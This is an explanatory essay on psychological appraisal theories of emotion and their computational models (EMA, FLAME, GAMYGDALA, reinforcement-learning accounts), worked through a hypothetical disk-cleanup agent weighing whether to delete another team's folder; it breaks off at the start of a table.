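# Appraisal models of emotion as a way for AI agents to weigh situations

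## What appraisal models are and how one could weigh a situation

Appraisal theories are psychological theories about how emotions arise. They hold that an emotion follows from a person's judgment, or appraisal, of an event: whether it matters to their goals, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their norms. For example, one skier at the top of a steep run may be afraid because she thinks it is beyond her, while another is excited by the same run because he thinks it is hard but within his ability.

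An appraisal model specifies which judgments matter, how to make them and what they lead to. Since the 1980s researchers have written such models as computer programs, mostly to study human emotion or to give animated characters believable reactions. The models appeal to people who build AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by acting on their own) because they offer a worked-out way to tell situations where an act is harmless from those where the same act can do serious damage.

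The modern theory began in the 1960s with the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus, though the idea goes back to Aristotle. In *Appraisal theories of emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues define appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for a person's well-being, which covers everything the person cares about, including needs, attachments, values and current goals. The dimensions of this judgment, called appraisal variables, include goal relevance, goal congruence (whether the event helps or harms the goal), certainty, agency (who or what caused the event) and coping potential in most versions of the theory. A woman kept awake by her neighbor's noise appraises it as bad for her goals and caused by someone else, and she may be unsure whether she can change it. On this view, the same event can lead to different emotions depending on the person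 and the occasion, but the link between appraisals and emotions is fairly stable.

Some early evidence for appraisal models came from film experiments that Lazarus (1993) recalls in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*. His group showed people distressing footage, including a safety film with bloody woodworking accidents, and varied only the recorded passage that viewers heard beforehand. One passage denied the harm, for instance by saying the accidents were staged. Another encouraged a detached, intellectual interest, and a third dwelt on the pain. Compared with viewers who heard no introduction, those who heard the denying or detached passages reported much less distress and showed weaker reactions in heart rate and skin conductance. The passage about pain increased both the distress and the physical reactions. Since the footage was the same, the difference came from how people construed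 it. It is less clear which judgment mattered, because a passage about staged accidents changes several at once. Psychologists also still dispute how far appraisals cause emotions at all.

### Three versions of the theory

According to JoVE's *Lazarus's Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, Lazarus divided appraisal into two steps. In primary appraisal, a person classifies a stressful event as harm, threat or challenge. In secondary appraisal, they consider what resources they have for dealing with it. Harm has already happened, threat is harm still to come, and a challenge is a difficult demand that the person feels confident of meeting. This definition of challenge includes a judgment about coping, so the two steps cannot be completely separate. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, Lazarus (1991) also distinguished appraisal from knowledge, which is what someone believes about how things work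 or what is going on. Knowledge carries no emotion until the person has something to gain or lose.

Klaus Scherer's component process model (CPM) further divides the judgment into four groups of checks. The table combines the lists in the textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* and in *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography*.

| Group of checks | What the person judges | Individual checks |
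|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this event matter to me or my group? | Novelty, pleasantness, goal relevance |
| Implications | What will follow from it? | Cause, probability of outcomes, departure from expectation, conduciveness to goals, urgency |
| Coping potential | How well can I change it or adjust to it? | Controllability, power and resources, ability to adjust |
| Normative significance | How does it fit my standards and other people's? | Internal standards, external standards |

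The result of each check is a matter of degree, and the emotion depends on the whole pattern of results. Scherer holds that the four groups of checks run in a fixed order, beginning with relevance. Moors and colleagues report that other appraisal theorists find this too restrictive. Even if the order is wrong as psychology, it is practical for a programmer, because a program can skip the remaining checks when an event fails the relevance check.

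The OCC model, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, sorts judgments by their object. People judge events as desirable or undesirable in light of their goals, actions as praiseworthy or blameworthy in light of their standards, and objects as appealing or unappealing in light of their tastes. Combinations of these judgments define 22 emotions. Anger, for example, combines an undesirable event with someone else's blameworthy action. Such rules are easy to program, and many emotion programs use them. But the model mainly maps judgments to emotion labels and leaves open how an agent should reach those judgments. Its three basic judgments also leave out coping potential, a serious gap for an agent that has to decide what to do next.

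### The appraisal loop

Programs built on these theories look very different from one another. Marsella, Gratch and Petta, in *Computational Models of Emotion*, argue that much of the difference disappears once one takes the programs apart, and they describe a common cycle:

1. The program represents the situation in a form that relates events to the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. It computes appraisal variables from that representation, such as how undesirable an event is, how likely, and how well the agent could deal with it.
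3. It maps the variables to an affective state, which may be an emotion label, a point on scales such as pleasure and arousal, or both, and gives the state an intensity.
4. The state changes what the agent does or how it thinks.
5. The changed situation goes back to the first step for a new appraisal.

Few programs implement every step with equal care, and the second step is the most relevant to weighing situations. In ALMA, the developer writes labels in advance that specify how a character should appraise particular states or actions. For example, if Sven attacks Valerie, Valerie finds it undesirable. Such a label accounts only for the circumstances its developer thought to include. EMA, a program by Marsella and Gratch, instead derives the judgment from an explicit plan, so an action is undesirable when its effects threaten the agent's plan for reaching a goal. If the plan changes, the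 appraisal changes too, and nobody has to rewrite a label.

Small choices in the third step also matter. Marsella and colleagues note that EMA computes the intensity of hope and fear by multiplying the utility at stake by its probability, while another program, FLAME, adds the two. Multiplication produces no fear of a disaster with zero probability, but simple addition still produces some, which would be odd in an agent that uses fear to set its priorities.

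The fourth step determines whether the cycle closes. A robot whose battery is running out might merely display fear, which helps only if a person is nearby to plug it in. Marsella and colleagues call this an open loop. In a closed loop, the fear leads the robot to look for power, which addresses the cause directly. An agent can also close the loop internally by giving up the goal or changing its beliefs about the threat, which lowers the distress equally well but doesn't recharge the battery.

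### The same act with a different value

Context-sensitive valuation means weighting the same act or outcome differently when the relevant circumstances differ. A fixed score, by contrast, adds a set number of points for each finished task and subtracts a set number for each error, whatever the situation. Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, trace a similar contrast through evolution. A reflex ties a specific stimulus to a specific response, which works for simple creatures but becomes a liability for those that deal with the world in more complicated ways. A predator, for instance, may pose little danger unless it is hungry or provoked, so an animal that responds the same way every time it sees one will often be wrong. The value of a way of coping also depends on the situation. Lazarus gives the example of students who avoid thinking about an exam. This spares them useless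 distress while they wait for grades, but keeps them from studying if they do it before the exam.

Suppose an AI agent must free disk space before a large job starts at six o'clock. It plans to delete an old folder, which would free enough. Just before deleting it, the agent finds that someone from another team edited files in the folder last week, so the folder may belong to them. A fixed score for gigabytes freed would not reflect this discovery.

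The first question is whether the discovery is relevant to the agent. It is relevant only if the other team's work is among the things the agent has reason to protect; otherwise the edit history is cold knowledge in Lazarus's sense. If the agent does have that concern, deletion helps one goal and threatens another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting the deadline is worth 10 units, losing files the other team needs is worth −40, and the chance that they need them is 0.3. Deletion was worth 10 before the discovery and is now worth 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2.

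Coping potential changes the figure again. If the agent can restore the folder from a backup, so that only 5 percent of the possible loss is permanent, the expected loss falls from 12 to 0.6 and deletion is worth 9.4. Coping potential also includes other ways to reach the goal. If the agent could free the same space by compressing its own logs, it would meet the deadline without risk, and deleting the folder would gain it nothing.

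Norm compatibility is separate from expected damage. Suppose the company forbids deleting files without asking if they may belong to another team, and the agent assigns a penalty of 15 to breaking this rule. The value of deletion then drops to −5.6, even with a good backup. The penalty is for acting without permission, so it would apply even if the files turned out to be worthless. The result also depends on whose norms the agent consults. *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* gives the example of a teenager who tries a first cigarette and feels pride by the standards of friends and shame by those of parents. Similarly, an agent that considers only its own team's instruction to clear the disk may find nothing wrong with the deletion.

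| Circumstances | Value of "delete" |
|---|---|
| The folder is the agent's own scratch space | 10 |
| It may belong to another team, with no backup | −2 |
| It may belong to another team, with a backup | 9.4 |
| As above, and a rule requires asking first | −5.6 |
| The other team replies that it no longer needs the folder | 10 |

The last row shows the loop. Asking the owner is a way of coping, and the answer changes the situation, which the agent then appraises again. But asking takes time, so it becomes a weaker option as six o'clock approaches.

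All of this depends on accurate judgments. Without a backup, deletion breaks even when the chance that the other team needs the files is 0.25, so an agent that put the chance at 0.2 would go ahead. An agent that wrongly believed there was a working backup would value the deletion at 9.4 when it is worth −2, before applying any rule about permission. Scherer (2010) argues in *Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines* that people, too, need a realistic view of an event's implications and a correct estimate of their own coping potential to have appropriate emotions, and that they both overestimate and underestimate their power.

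### What appraisal adds to a utility function

The arithmetic above doesn't need a theory of emotion. A utility function, the standard tool of decision theory, assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, and its designer can describe outcomes in detail. If the description includes who owned the folder, whether a backup existed and whether anyone gave permission, expected utility will rank deletion differently depending on those facts. The formula in the example is in effect a utility function of this kind.

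The point can be put more generally. Suppose an appraisal model computes variables f₁ to fₖ from a situation *s* and an act *a*, and combines them into a value:

V(s, a) = g(f₁(s, a), …, fₖ(s, a))

Then V is a single function of situation and act, and a designer could have written it down without mentioning appraisal. But not every such function can be written in terms of a given set of appraisal variables, because two cases that score the same on every variable must get the same value, even if they differ in some way that matters. So an appraisal model with a short list of variables can express fewer preferences than an unrestricted utility function.

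The case for appraisal has to rest on usefulness. A function that scores whole situations is easy to define but very hard to write down or learn, because there are so many situations. Appraisal theory proposes a short list of features that people seem to use across many kinds of events, and an agent that has learned to care about reversibility when deleting folders might apply the same variable to emails or payments. Designers can also use the list to catch features they might otherwise miss, since someone who scores a cleanup by gigabytes freed may never think of permission. When an agent goes wrong, separate variables let an engineer check whether it misjudged ownership or judged it correctly but gave it too little weight.

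Another argument for appraisal models is that an agent has limited time and cannot evaluate every consequence of every act. *Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2007) proposes that a model of human emotions can supply useful rules of thumb. Marsella and colleagues trace a related idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1967 that emotions interrupt ongoing thought when a neglected goal needs attention. In the disk case, the edit history would make the agent interrupt the cleanup and turn to the question of ownership. A conventional planner could also have an interrupt, so a fair test would compare the two designs with the same information and computing time.

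Appraisal theory is weakest on the function *g*, which does the weighing. Marsella and colleagues observe that theorists have had relatively little to offer on how several appraisals of one situation combine into an overall state. Lazarus's, Scherer's and the OCC schemes give no basis for setting the penalty for a broken rule at 15 and the penalty for a lost folder at 40. Those values have to come from the designer, from training or from human judgments, as they would for any utility function.

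### Theory, design and diagnosis

People use appraisal models for different purposes, and each requires different evidence. A theory of human emotion has to match what people feel, report and do, while a design for an agent has to make the agent act better. Appraisal models can also serve as diagnostics for AI systems not built on appraisal theory. For example, an engineer could give a cleanup agent the same folder many times, varying only the folder's owner, its backup status or the agent's permissions, and see whether the agent's choice changes. In some systems, researchers can also look for appraisal variables in the internal activity.

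Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, regard explaining human emotions and designing emotional agents as closely linked, because an agent with truly human-like emotions requires a faithful model of human ones. That is true of human-like agents, but a cleanup agent doesn't need to resemble a person, and some features that make a model faithful could make it a bad design. For example, EMA includes wishful thinking because people under stress sometimes change their beliefs to feel better. An agent that coped with its deadline this way could come to believe that nobody used the folder, and then delete the files.

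An agent that leaves other teams' folders alone may be weighing ownership, or it may have learned to avoid certain folder names. Only testing it on further variations of the situation would show which. Scherer's advice for people who respond badly to events also suits agents. He recommends examining the appraisal separately from the step from appraisal to response, because either can fail while the other works.

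None of these uses settles whether a machine feels anything. Reisenzein and colleagues describe the emotions of artificial agents as internal states that play causal roles similar to those of human emotions, but they don't claim that existing agents have conscious experiences. Moors and colleagues write that even in people, the output of appraisal is unconscious by default, and only part of it may enter conscious feeling.

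## Judging relevance and desirability from an explicit plan

To judge what an event means for its goals, an agent needs some record of how the two connect. EMA, named after Lazarus's book *Emotion and Adaptation*, keeps this record as a plan, which Marsella and Gratch (2009) call the causal interpretation. It covers past events, the current state of the world and possible future actions. Each action has preconditions and effects, and links between actions show where the effect of one makes another possible or blocks it.

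The causal interpretation also contains probabilities, utilities, beliefs and intentions. Intentions separate actions the agent has committed to from those it is only considering. For the disk-cleanup agent, the past would include the other team's edits, and the present would include a nearly full disk. The future would include a chain of steps in which deleting the folder frees space, so a job finishes on time. Another link would connect the deletion to the loss of the other team's files.

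### Slow inference and fast appraisal

Scherer's fixed order of checks saves effort, since an event that fails the relevance check needs no further work. Marsella and Gratch, however, see inference as the slow part, such as planning or working out what someone else intends. Appraisal only examines features of the result, so it can be fast and all the checks can run at once. The checks may still seem to follow an order, because people usually notice that something has happened before they work out what it implies.

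EMA runs on Soar, a general architecture for modeling human thought, which has a similar division. Soar takes deliberate steps, such as adding an action to a plan, one at a time. Other rules fire automatically and in parallel whenever its working memory changes, and EMA's appraisals are rules of this kind. Gratch and Marsella explain in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* that Soar also withdraws a rule's conclusion when its conditions no longer hold. If the planner finds a way around an obstacle, the appraisal that the goal is blocked disappears automatically.

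Marsella and Gratch illustrate the approach with 2.6 seconds of video. They were filming actors for a study of gestures when a pigeon flew in through the window. One actor, holding an umbrella, raised her eyebrows, dropped her jaw, backed away and lifted the umbrella as if to hit the bird. Then she relaxed, covered her mouth and moved forward to help it, apparently smiling.

In their simulation, an unexplained sound produces surprise, and the agent turns toward it. About 200 milliseconds later, it sees a bird approaching and infers that the bird may attack. Injury is undesirable, uncertain and seems hard to prevent, so the appraisal produces fear and the agent backs away. Backing away happens to give it enough room to swing the umbrella. Since it can now stop the attack, anger replaces fear and it plans to strike. Then the bird gets stuck in the other actor's hair. The probability of an attack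 drops to zero, harm to the bird becomes the main concern, and the agent goes to help. The agent applies the same appraisal rules throughout, to changing information.

The simulation shows that a single fast appraisal process can produce such a sequence, but it doesn't show that people work this way. Marsella and Gratch point out that Scherer's ordered checks, or a theory with separate fast and slow appraisals, would also fit the episode. They set the delays by hand, which gave them a lot of freedom to match the video. Most of the sequence depends on the inference that the bird might attack, which came from a rule they wrote for this scenario because EMA had no general way to recognize intentions. The model also predicted anger at the bird's injury, but the actor looked concerned.

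The advantage of this division of labor for an AI agent is that new information in the plan immediately changes the appraisals that depend on it. EMA also keeps part of the computational saving from Scherer's order, because it computes the remaining variables only for relevant states. But appraisal can't make up for missing inferences. The disk agent may have read the folder's edit history and still not detect any danger if it hasn't yet inferred that deleting recently edited files could destroy someone's work.

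### Relevance, desirability, likelihood and expectedness

EMA appraises every state in the causal interpretation separately. A state is relevant if it has a utility other than zero for some agent, or if it affects another state that does. Almost everything has some indirect effect on something that matters, so in *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, Gratch and Marsella have the program ignore anything with a utility between −1 and 1 on a scale from −100 to 100.

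Desirability is the value of the state to the agent. Some states matter in themselves, while others matter only as steps toward a goal. Free disk space, for instance, is useful because the job needs it. The technical report calculates the value of such a step *s* from the goals *g* that it serves:

U(s) = Σ U(g) × P(g)/P(s) × (1 − R(s))

Here P(g)/P(s) is the chance of reaching the goal once the step has succeeded, and R(s) is the chance of finding another way to achieve the step if the current plan fails.

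A step gets a high value when the goal depends on it and the agent has no good substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting the deadline has a utility of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Deleting the folder frees enough space with probability 0.75, and with enough space the job finishes on time with probability 0.8, so the probability of meeting the deadline is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the agent has only a 0.2 chance of finding space some other way, the free space has a value of 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.512. If the option of compressing its own logs raises that chance, R(s), to 0.9, the value falls to 0.064.

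For simplicity, Gratch and Marsella treat the probabilities in this calculation as independent and multiply them. The result can be badly wrong. If the folder and its backup are on the same failing disk, and each has a 10 percent chance of being lost, multiplying gives a 1 percent chance of losing both, but the true figure is close to 10 percent.

Likelihood is the probability that a state holds. EMA derives it from the plan for future states and sets it to zero or one for past and present states. Expectedness is low when something changes that no known action could have changed, as when the pigeon arrives. This rule misses the surprise of an action failing to have its expected effect, which is one of the clearest signs that an agent has misunderstood its situation. If the disk agent deletes the folder and the disk stays full, EMA would not register surprise, because no unexplained change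 has occurred.

### From appraisals to emotions

EMA stores the variables for each state in a data structure called an appraisal frame. It then assigns emotion labels to the frame according to a short set of rules:

| Emotion | Appraisal pattern |
|---|---|
| Surprise | The state is unexpected |
| Hope | Desirable and not yet certain |
| Joy | Desirable and certain |
| Fear | Undesirable and not yet certain |
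| Sadness | Undesirable and certain |
| Anger | Undesirable, caused by someone else, and at least partly controllable |
| Guilt | Undesirable for someone else and caused by the agent itself |

A frame can carry more than one label, so unexpected good news produces both joy and surprise. Marsella and Gratch treat the labels mainly as a convenience, for example when choosing a facial expression. The underlying variables determine how the agent responds. Two frames labeled "fear" can therefore lead to different behavior if the agent can prevent one harm but not the other.

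EMA appraises each effect of an action separately, so one action can produce hope and fear at the same time. In one of Gratch and Marsella's scenarios, a virtual oncologist, Dr. Tom, discusses morphine with the mother of a dying boy. Dr. Tom believes the drug would relieve the boy's pain but hasten his death. The expected utility of giving it is small because the large benefit and the large harm nearly cancel out. EMA keeps the two strong appraisals separate, whereas expected utility alone would make the decision look much like one with nothing at stake.

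An AI agent could use this information to recognize decisions it should refer to a person. A decision-theoretic agent could do the same if it kept its list of outcomes after adding them up, so the benefit comes from keeping the outcomes separate and doesn't require emotion labels.

### Which appraisal sets the response

The agent has a frame for every relevant state, so it needs a way to choose which one to act on. In EMA, whenever a deliberate step reads or changes part of the plan, the frames for that part become active. EMA adds the agent's mood to the intensity of each active frame, and the frame with the highest total determines the response.

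The intensity of hope or fear is the magnitude of desirability multiplied by likelihood. To compute mood, EMA adds up the intensities of all frames labeled with each emotion and converts each sum to a number between zero and one.

The disk-cleanup agent shows how these rules interact. The numbers are again illustrative. Meeting the deadline has a utility of 0.8 and a probability of 0.6, so the intensity of hope is 0.48. Losing files that the other team needs has a utility of −1. The agent first puts the probability of that loss at 0.1, so the intensity of fear is 0.10. When it discovers last week's edits, it raises the probability to 0.6, so fear rises to 0.60. Suppose that the agent's mood contains 0.30 of hope and 0.05 of fear.

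| Situation | Hope of meeting the deadline | Fear of losing files | Response follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery, without mood | 0.48 | 0.10 | Hope |
| After the discovery, without mood | 0.48 | 0.60 | Fear |
| After the discovery, with mood | 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78 | 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 | Hope |

Without mood, the discovery correctly leads the agent to stop treating the folder as a way to meet its deadline and start treating it as something to protect. When mood is included, the threat is no longer the agent's focus and the agent continues with its plan, although nothing about the folder has changed. The discovery lowers the expected utility of deletion from 0.38 to −0.12 whether or not mood is included.

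EMA computes mood by adding up every frame, so hope can dominate only if the agent has other reasons for hope, such as several unrelated jobs that are going well. Success on those jobs would make the agent more likely to delete another team's files. Marsella and Gratch included mood because unrelated feelings affect human judgment. Sad music, for example, can make hills seem steeper. That is a good reason to include mood in a model of people, but a cleanup agent would be better off without it.

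How much mood can distort the result depends on the scale. On Gratch and Marsella's scale, the two intensities would be 48 and 60, while mood never exceeds 1. If a program adds mood to each intensity, it can change the outcome only when the intensities are nearly tied. In the example above, utilities and mood are on similar scales, which gives mood much more weight. Anyone who builds on EMA would need to choose this weight deliberately.

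*FLAME* limits the influence of mood more explicitly. El-Nasr, Yen and Ioerger (2000) built the model for software characters and tested it in a simulated pet. The pet's mood is positive or negative, depending on which emotions were stronger over the last five time steps. Mood determines which of two opposing emotions prevails only when their intensities are close, such as joy at 0.25 and anger at 0.20. With hope at 0.48 and fear at 0.60, the gap would be too large for mood to matter.

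Removing mood wouldn't solve every problem with EMA's rule, because the response would still follow a single frame. Suppose deleting a folder threatens three teams, and the fear for each is 0.30. Hope at 0.48 is stronger than each fear, so it sets the response, even though the combined expected harm is 0.90. An agent that has to weigh many small harms against one large benefit needs to add up the harms. Gratch and Marsella's training system did so to some extent, since its planner compared alternative plans by their positive and negative appraisals, but this helps only when the agent has another plan to compare.

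The choice of active frames can also exclude a threat. If someone asks the disk agent whether it will finish by six, it may only need to look at the deadline to answer, so the frame for the other team's files stays inactive. Gratch and Marsella note that EMA can reproduce framing effects, in which people judge the same option differently depending on how someone presents it. This is a weakness in an agent that people instruct in ordinary language.

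The rule can work well, however, for directing attention. Gratch and Marsella used EMA in a military training simulation in which a student officer arrives at a road accident that has injured a boy. If the student asks "what happened?", EMA picks the event with the strongest appraisal, which is the accident. A program that picks the most recent event would answer that the student has just arrived. An AI agent could use appraisal in the same way to decide what to examine first, and then weigh all the consequences before it acts.

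### What the designer writes by hand

Other symbolic systems divide the work between designer and program differently. What the designer must supply largely determines which changes in a situation the program can take into account.

| System | What the designer writes | What the program works out |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | Actions, their conditions and effects, probabilities and utilities | How events affect goals through the plan, and the resulting appraisals |
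| FLAME | Rules that turn effects on goals into desirability, and emotions into behavior | Expectations and standards, which it learns from experience |
| GAMYGDALA | Goals with utilities, and the effect of each event on each goal | Desirability, changes in the likelihood of goals, and emotions |
| FAtiMA | Characters and how they appraise particular or general events | Emotions that follow from those appraisals |
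| ALMA | Labels for events and actions, and personality traits | Emotions and mood, including a starting mood based on personality |

FLAME's designer writes rules in ordinary terms such as "highly negative" and "extremely important". For instance, taking away the pet's food dish has a highly negative effect on the extremely important goal of not starving, so the event is highly undesirable. El-Nasr and colleagues turn such rules into numbers using fuzzy logic, in which an event can be partly "slightly negative" and partly "highly negative". Desirability depends on the importance of the goal, so losing the dish matters less to a pet that has just eaten. Unlike EMA, FLAME also learns from experience what tends to follow what.

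But because FLAME adds probability and desirability, its fear responds weakly to new evidence. The intensity is 2 × expectation² − desirability. With a desirability of −1, a 0.1 chance of losing the files produces a fear of 1.02, and a 0.6 chance produces 1.72, an increase of about 69%. The same discovery multiplied fear by six in EMA.

Popescu, Broekens and van Someren (2013) designed GAMYGDALA, an emotion engine for computer game characters, so that developers could add it to any game, as they would a physics engine. They therefore left out planning and reasoning. Instead, the developer gives each character goals with utilities from −1 to 1 and assigns each event a number for how far it helps or blocks a goal. The event's desirability is that number multiplied by the goal's utility. In their example, a monster attacks a princess, which brings the outcome "the princess dies" closer by 0.8.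 A knight who gives that outcome a utility of −1 appraises the attack at −0.8, while a monster that gives it a utility of 1 appraises the attack at 0.8.

This valuation is sensitive to context, but only in a limited way. The same event has a different value for characters with different goals, and nobody has to write a separate emotional reaction for each one. Changes in other circumstances are harder to handle. If the developer has assigned a number to the harm that deleting a folder does to another team, the engine will apply that number whether or not a backup exists, unless the game changes it. EMA could derive the difference from a plan that includes restoring the backup.

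GAMYGDALA also updates likelihoods crudely. When villagers hear a report, with a likelihood of 0.6, that monsters have surrounded their village, the engine sets the probability that the village will be destroyed at 0.8. When the report turns out to be false, the probability falls only to 0.5, because the formula counts a disproved report as no evidence either way. The villagers feel some relief, which may be enough for a game, but an agent deciding whether to evacuate the village would need a better estimate.

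FAtiMA began as the architecture behind FearNot!, an application that helps children deal with bullying through role-play with virtual characters. Mascarenhas, Guimarães and colleagues (2021) describe a later version, a set of open-source tools for creating characters. Its appraisal editor lets writers specify how a character should respond to an event, which gives them close control over the story. In ALMA, personality also affects the result. Sánchez-López and Cerezo (2019) report in *Designing emotional BDI agents* that ALMA calculates a character's initial mood from its personality traits. This helps make two characters react differently to the same scene, but such differences would be hard to justify in an agent that handles other people's files.

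### Hand-built knowledge and a fully observed present

EMA's appraisal rules apply to any domain, but someone has to describe each domain first. For the pigeon episode, Marsella and Gratch wrote eight propositions and seven actions to cover less than three seconds. The military training simulation needed 40 actions and about 50 states, and its planner chose steps from a prepared library of plans. Other systems have the same difficulty. Guimarães, Campos and colleagues describe authoring socially intelligent agents as laborious, because people must define rules and create content by hand for each scenario. An office computer, with its many files, permissions and dependencies, would take far more description than any of these scenarios, and EMA can't appraise anything the designer leaves out.

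The designer also supplies the utilities. In the oncologist scenario they are fixed numbers, such as −100 for hastening the boy's death, and Gratch and Marsella do not address where utilities come from. In the disk example, if losing the files had a utility of −0.7 instead of −1, fear after the discovery would be 0.42, and hope would determine the response even without the effect of mood.

EMA also can't directly represent doubt about the past or present. Marsella and Gratch assume that the agent can observe the world fully, so every statement about the past or present is either true or false. The disk agent, for example, doesn't know whether the folder belongs to another team. To represent this doubt, a designer has to turn it into one about the future, such as a 0.6 chance that deletion will destroy files someone needs. The intensity of fear is the same, but the plan no longer includes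 the question of who owns the folder, which the agent could settle by asking. Similarly, if the agent believes that it has a working backup, EMA gives that belief a probability of 1, even if the only evidence is an old log entry.

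## Computing appraisals from learned values

A reinforcement learning agent learns much of what EMA's designer has to write by hand. It takes actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually works out how good each action is in each situation. Some researchers have proposed that the numbers the agent computes while learning can also serve as appraisals.

### How an agent learns values

A reinforcement learning task consists of states, actions and rewards. A state is a situation the agent can be in, an action is something it can do there, and a reward is a number it receives afterward, which is negative for a penalty. These, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance.

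The agent learns an action value, q(s, a), which is the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can from then on. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward counts for 90 percent of its size if it comes one step later and 81 percent if it comes two steps later.

After each step, the agent compares the value it expected with a new estimate based on what happened. In Q-learning, a common method, the new estimate is the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The difference is the temporal difference (TD) error:

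TD error = r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

The agent then moves the old value part of the way toward the new estimate. The learning rate, α, determines how far.

Suppose the disk agent runs a cleanup script that it has learned to value at 6. It receives no immediate reward and discovers that the script has deleted another team's files. Its only available action now is to report the loss, which it values at −4. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, so the TD error is −3.6 − 6 = −9.6. With α at 0.1, the agent lowers the value of running the script by 0.96, from 6 to 5.04. The value keeps falling if this keeps happening. Over many repetitions, a late penalty, such as a complaint the next morning, also lowers the values of the earlier actions that led to it.

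Because the agent learns a value for each action in each state, it can learn that deletion is good in one situation and bad in another. But it can only learn distinctions that its states contain. Suppose deleting one of its own folders is worth 10, deleting another team's folder is worth -30, and three quarters of the folders it deletes are its own. If the state records only how full the disk is, the agent will learn an average value of zero for deleting any folder. It can take ownership into account only if it observes who owns the folder.

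### Emotion as a TD error

The case for linking these numbers to emotion comes mainly from Joost Broekens, one of the designers of GAMYGDALA. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) proposes that all emotions are manifestations of TD errors. In this theory, joy is a positive error, meaning things have just become better than expected, and distress is a negative one. He argues that emotions and TD errors have similar triggers, effects and purposes.

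Both arise when something changes that matters to the individual, and both are positive or negative relative to what came before. Someone who loses half of a one-million fortune has as much money as someone who has just won their first half million, but the two feel very different. Both also fade with repetition. If a person gives someone flowers and always gets a smile, the smile becomes expected and the error shrinks toward zero. If the smile then fails to appear, the error is negative. Broekens cites a finding that lottery winners were no happier than other people a year later. The value of their situation presumably stayed high, so he concludes that joy must track the change in value rather than the value itself.

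TD errors and emotions also have similar effects. A TD error raises or lowers the value of an action, which changes how likely the agent is to choose it again, and emotions change what people are inclined to do. According to Broekens, both serve to protect the individual's long-term well-being. This shared purpose is the least distinctive of the three similarities, because pain and hunger serve it too and Broekens does not count them as emotions.

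Hope and fear also require a model of how the agent's actions change the world, because they concern events that haven't happened yet. Broekens treats them as TD errors that an agent produces by imagining a possible future. He gives the example of his wife holding their six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine. She is afraid because she can imagine him falling, while the boy doesn't look that far ahead and isn't afraid. In simulations of an agent walking along a slippery cliff, Broekens and his colleagues found that fear grew when the cliff was closer, when the agent imagined more possible futures, and when it assumed less control over its own actions.

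An agent that has to avoid harm could use such a model to simulate deleting the files, compute the TD error beforehand, and look for another option. Without the model, it gets a TD error only after it has deleted them.

Broekens acknowledges that the theory doesn't cover mood or explain people's reactions to music and humor. Anger and guilt require the agent to work out who caused an event, which standard reinforcement learning doesn't do, and he finds no counterpart for appraisals of agency and norms. He doesn't count neutral surprise as an emotion because it is neither good nor bad. He says that a machine that learns this way simulates emotions without feeling them, just as a weather simulation doesn't produce rain.

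Similar roles don't make two things identical, so the theory needs evidence from people. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* summarizes a gambling experiment by Rutledge and colleagues, in which happiness rose after positive prediction errors and fell after negative ones. The result fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people like winning, because large wins tend to produce large positive errors.

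In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. In their first study, 101 people repeatedly chose between two images, each of which could win or lose them up to $5. They then saw what both images had paid and regularly rated how good or bad they felt. If only prediction errors mattered, a dollar of expected reward would lower the ratings by as much as a dollar of actual reward raised them. If people compared their result with what the other image had paid, that payment would lower the ratings, rather than the expected reward.

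The best explanation combined the reward itself, the prediction error, and the comparison with the other choice. People therefore care partly about the outcome itself, whether or not they expected it. Broekens might reply that adults are poor subjects for testing his theory because their habits, daydreams and ways of coping obscure the basic signal, but that reply makes the theory harder to test.

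Some researchers already use equations with several terms. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) represents happiness as a baseline plus separate terms for guaranteed rewards, expected value and prediction errors, with recent events counting more. It applies this equation to a series of OpenAI's models.

### Four appraisals from a learning agent

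Broekens's theory yields one signed number, which isn't enough to tell fear from anger. *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, 2023) therefore combines it with Scherer's component process model to predict how people feel while using technology. In the paper's opening example, two people get the same computer error during important work. Frank, a trainee, despairs because he can't do anything about it. David, an expert, can fix it but gets angry at the lost time.

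Of the 14 checks in Scherer's model, they compute four. Two use the amount by which the agent changes its old value, which is the learning rate times the TD error:

Δ = α[r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

- **Suddenness** = 1 − the share of past occasions on which this action in this state led to the new state. The agent keeps a count of these transitions.
- **Goal relevance** = |Δ|, the size of the update, whether positive or negative.
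- **Conduciveness** = 0.5 + 0.5 × Δ, after limiting Δ to the range from −1 to 1. An event that turns out exactly as expected scores 0.5, a very harmful one 0 and a very helpful one 1.
- **Power** = the average value of the actions available in the new state minus the value of the worst one. If there is only one action, or all actions are equally good, power is zero.

Zhang and colleagues define these measures, except for conduciveness, only up to a scaling factor. The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes all four as results of TD updates, but suddenness comes from counting transitions, and power comes from the learned values.

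The table shows how the measures behave when the disk agent's cleanup fails. Its results are unscaled, and the cases differ only in what the agent can do after it discovers the loss.

| Available actions and their values | Δ | Goal relevance | Conduciveness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
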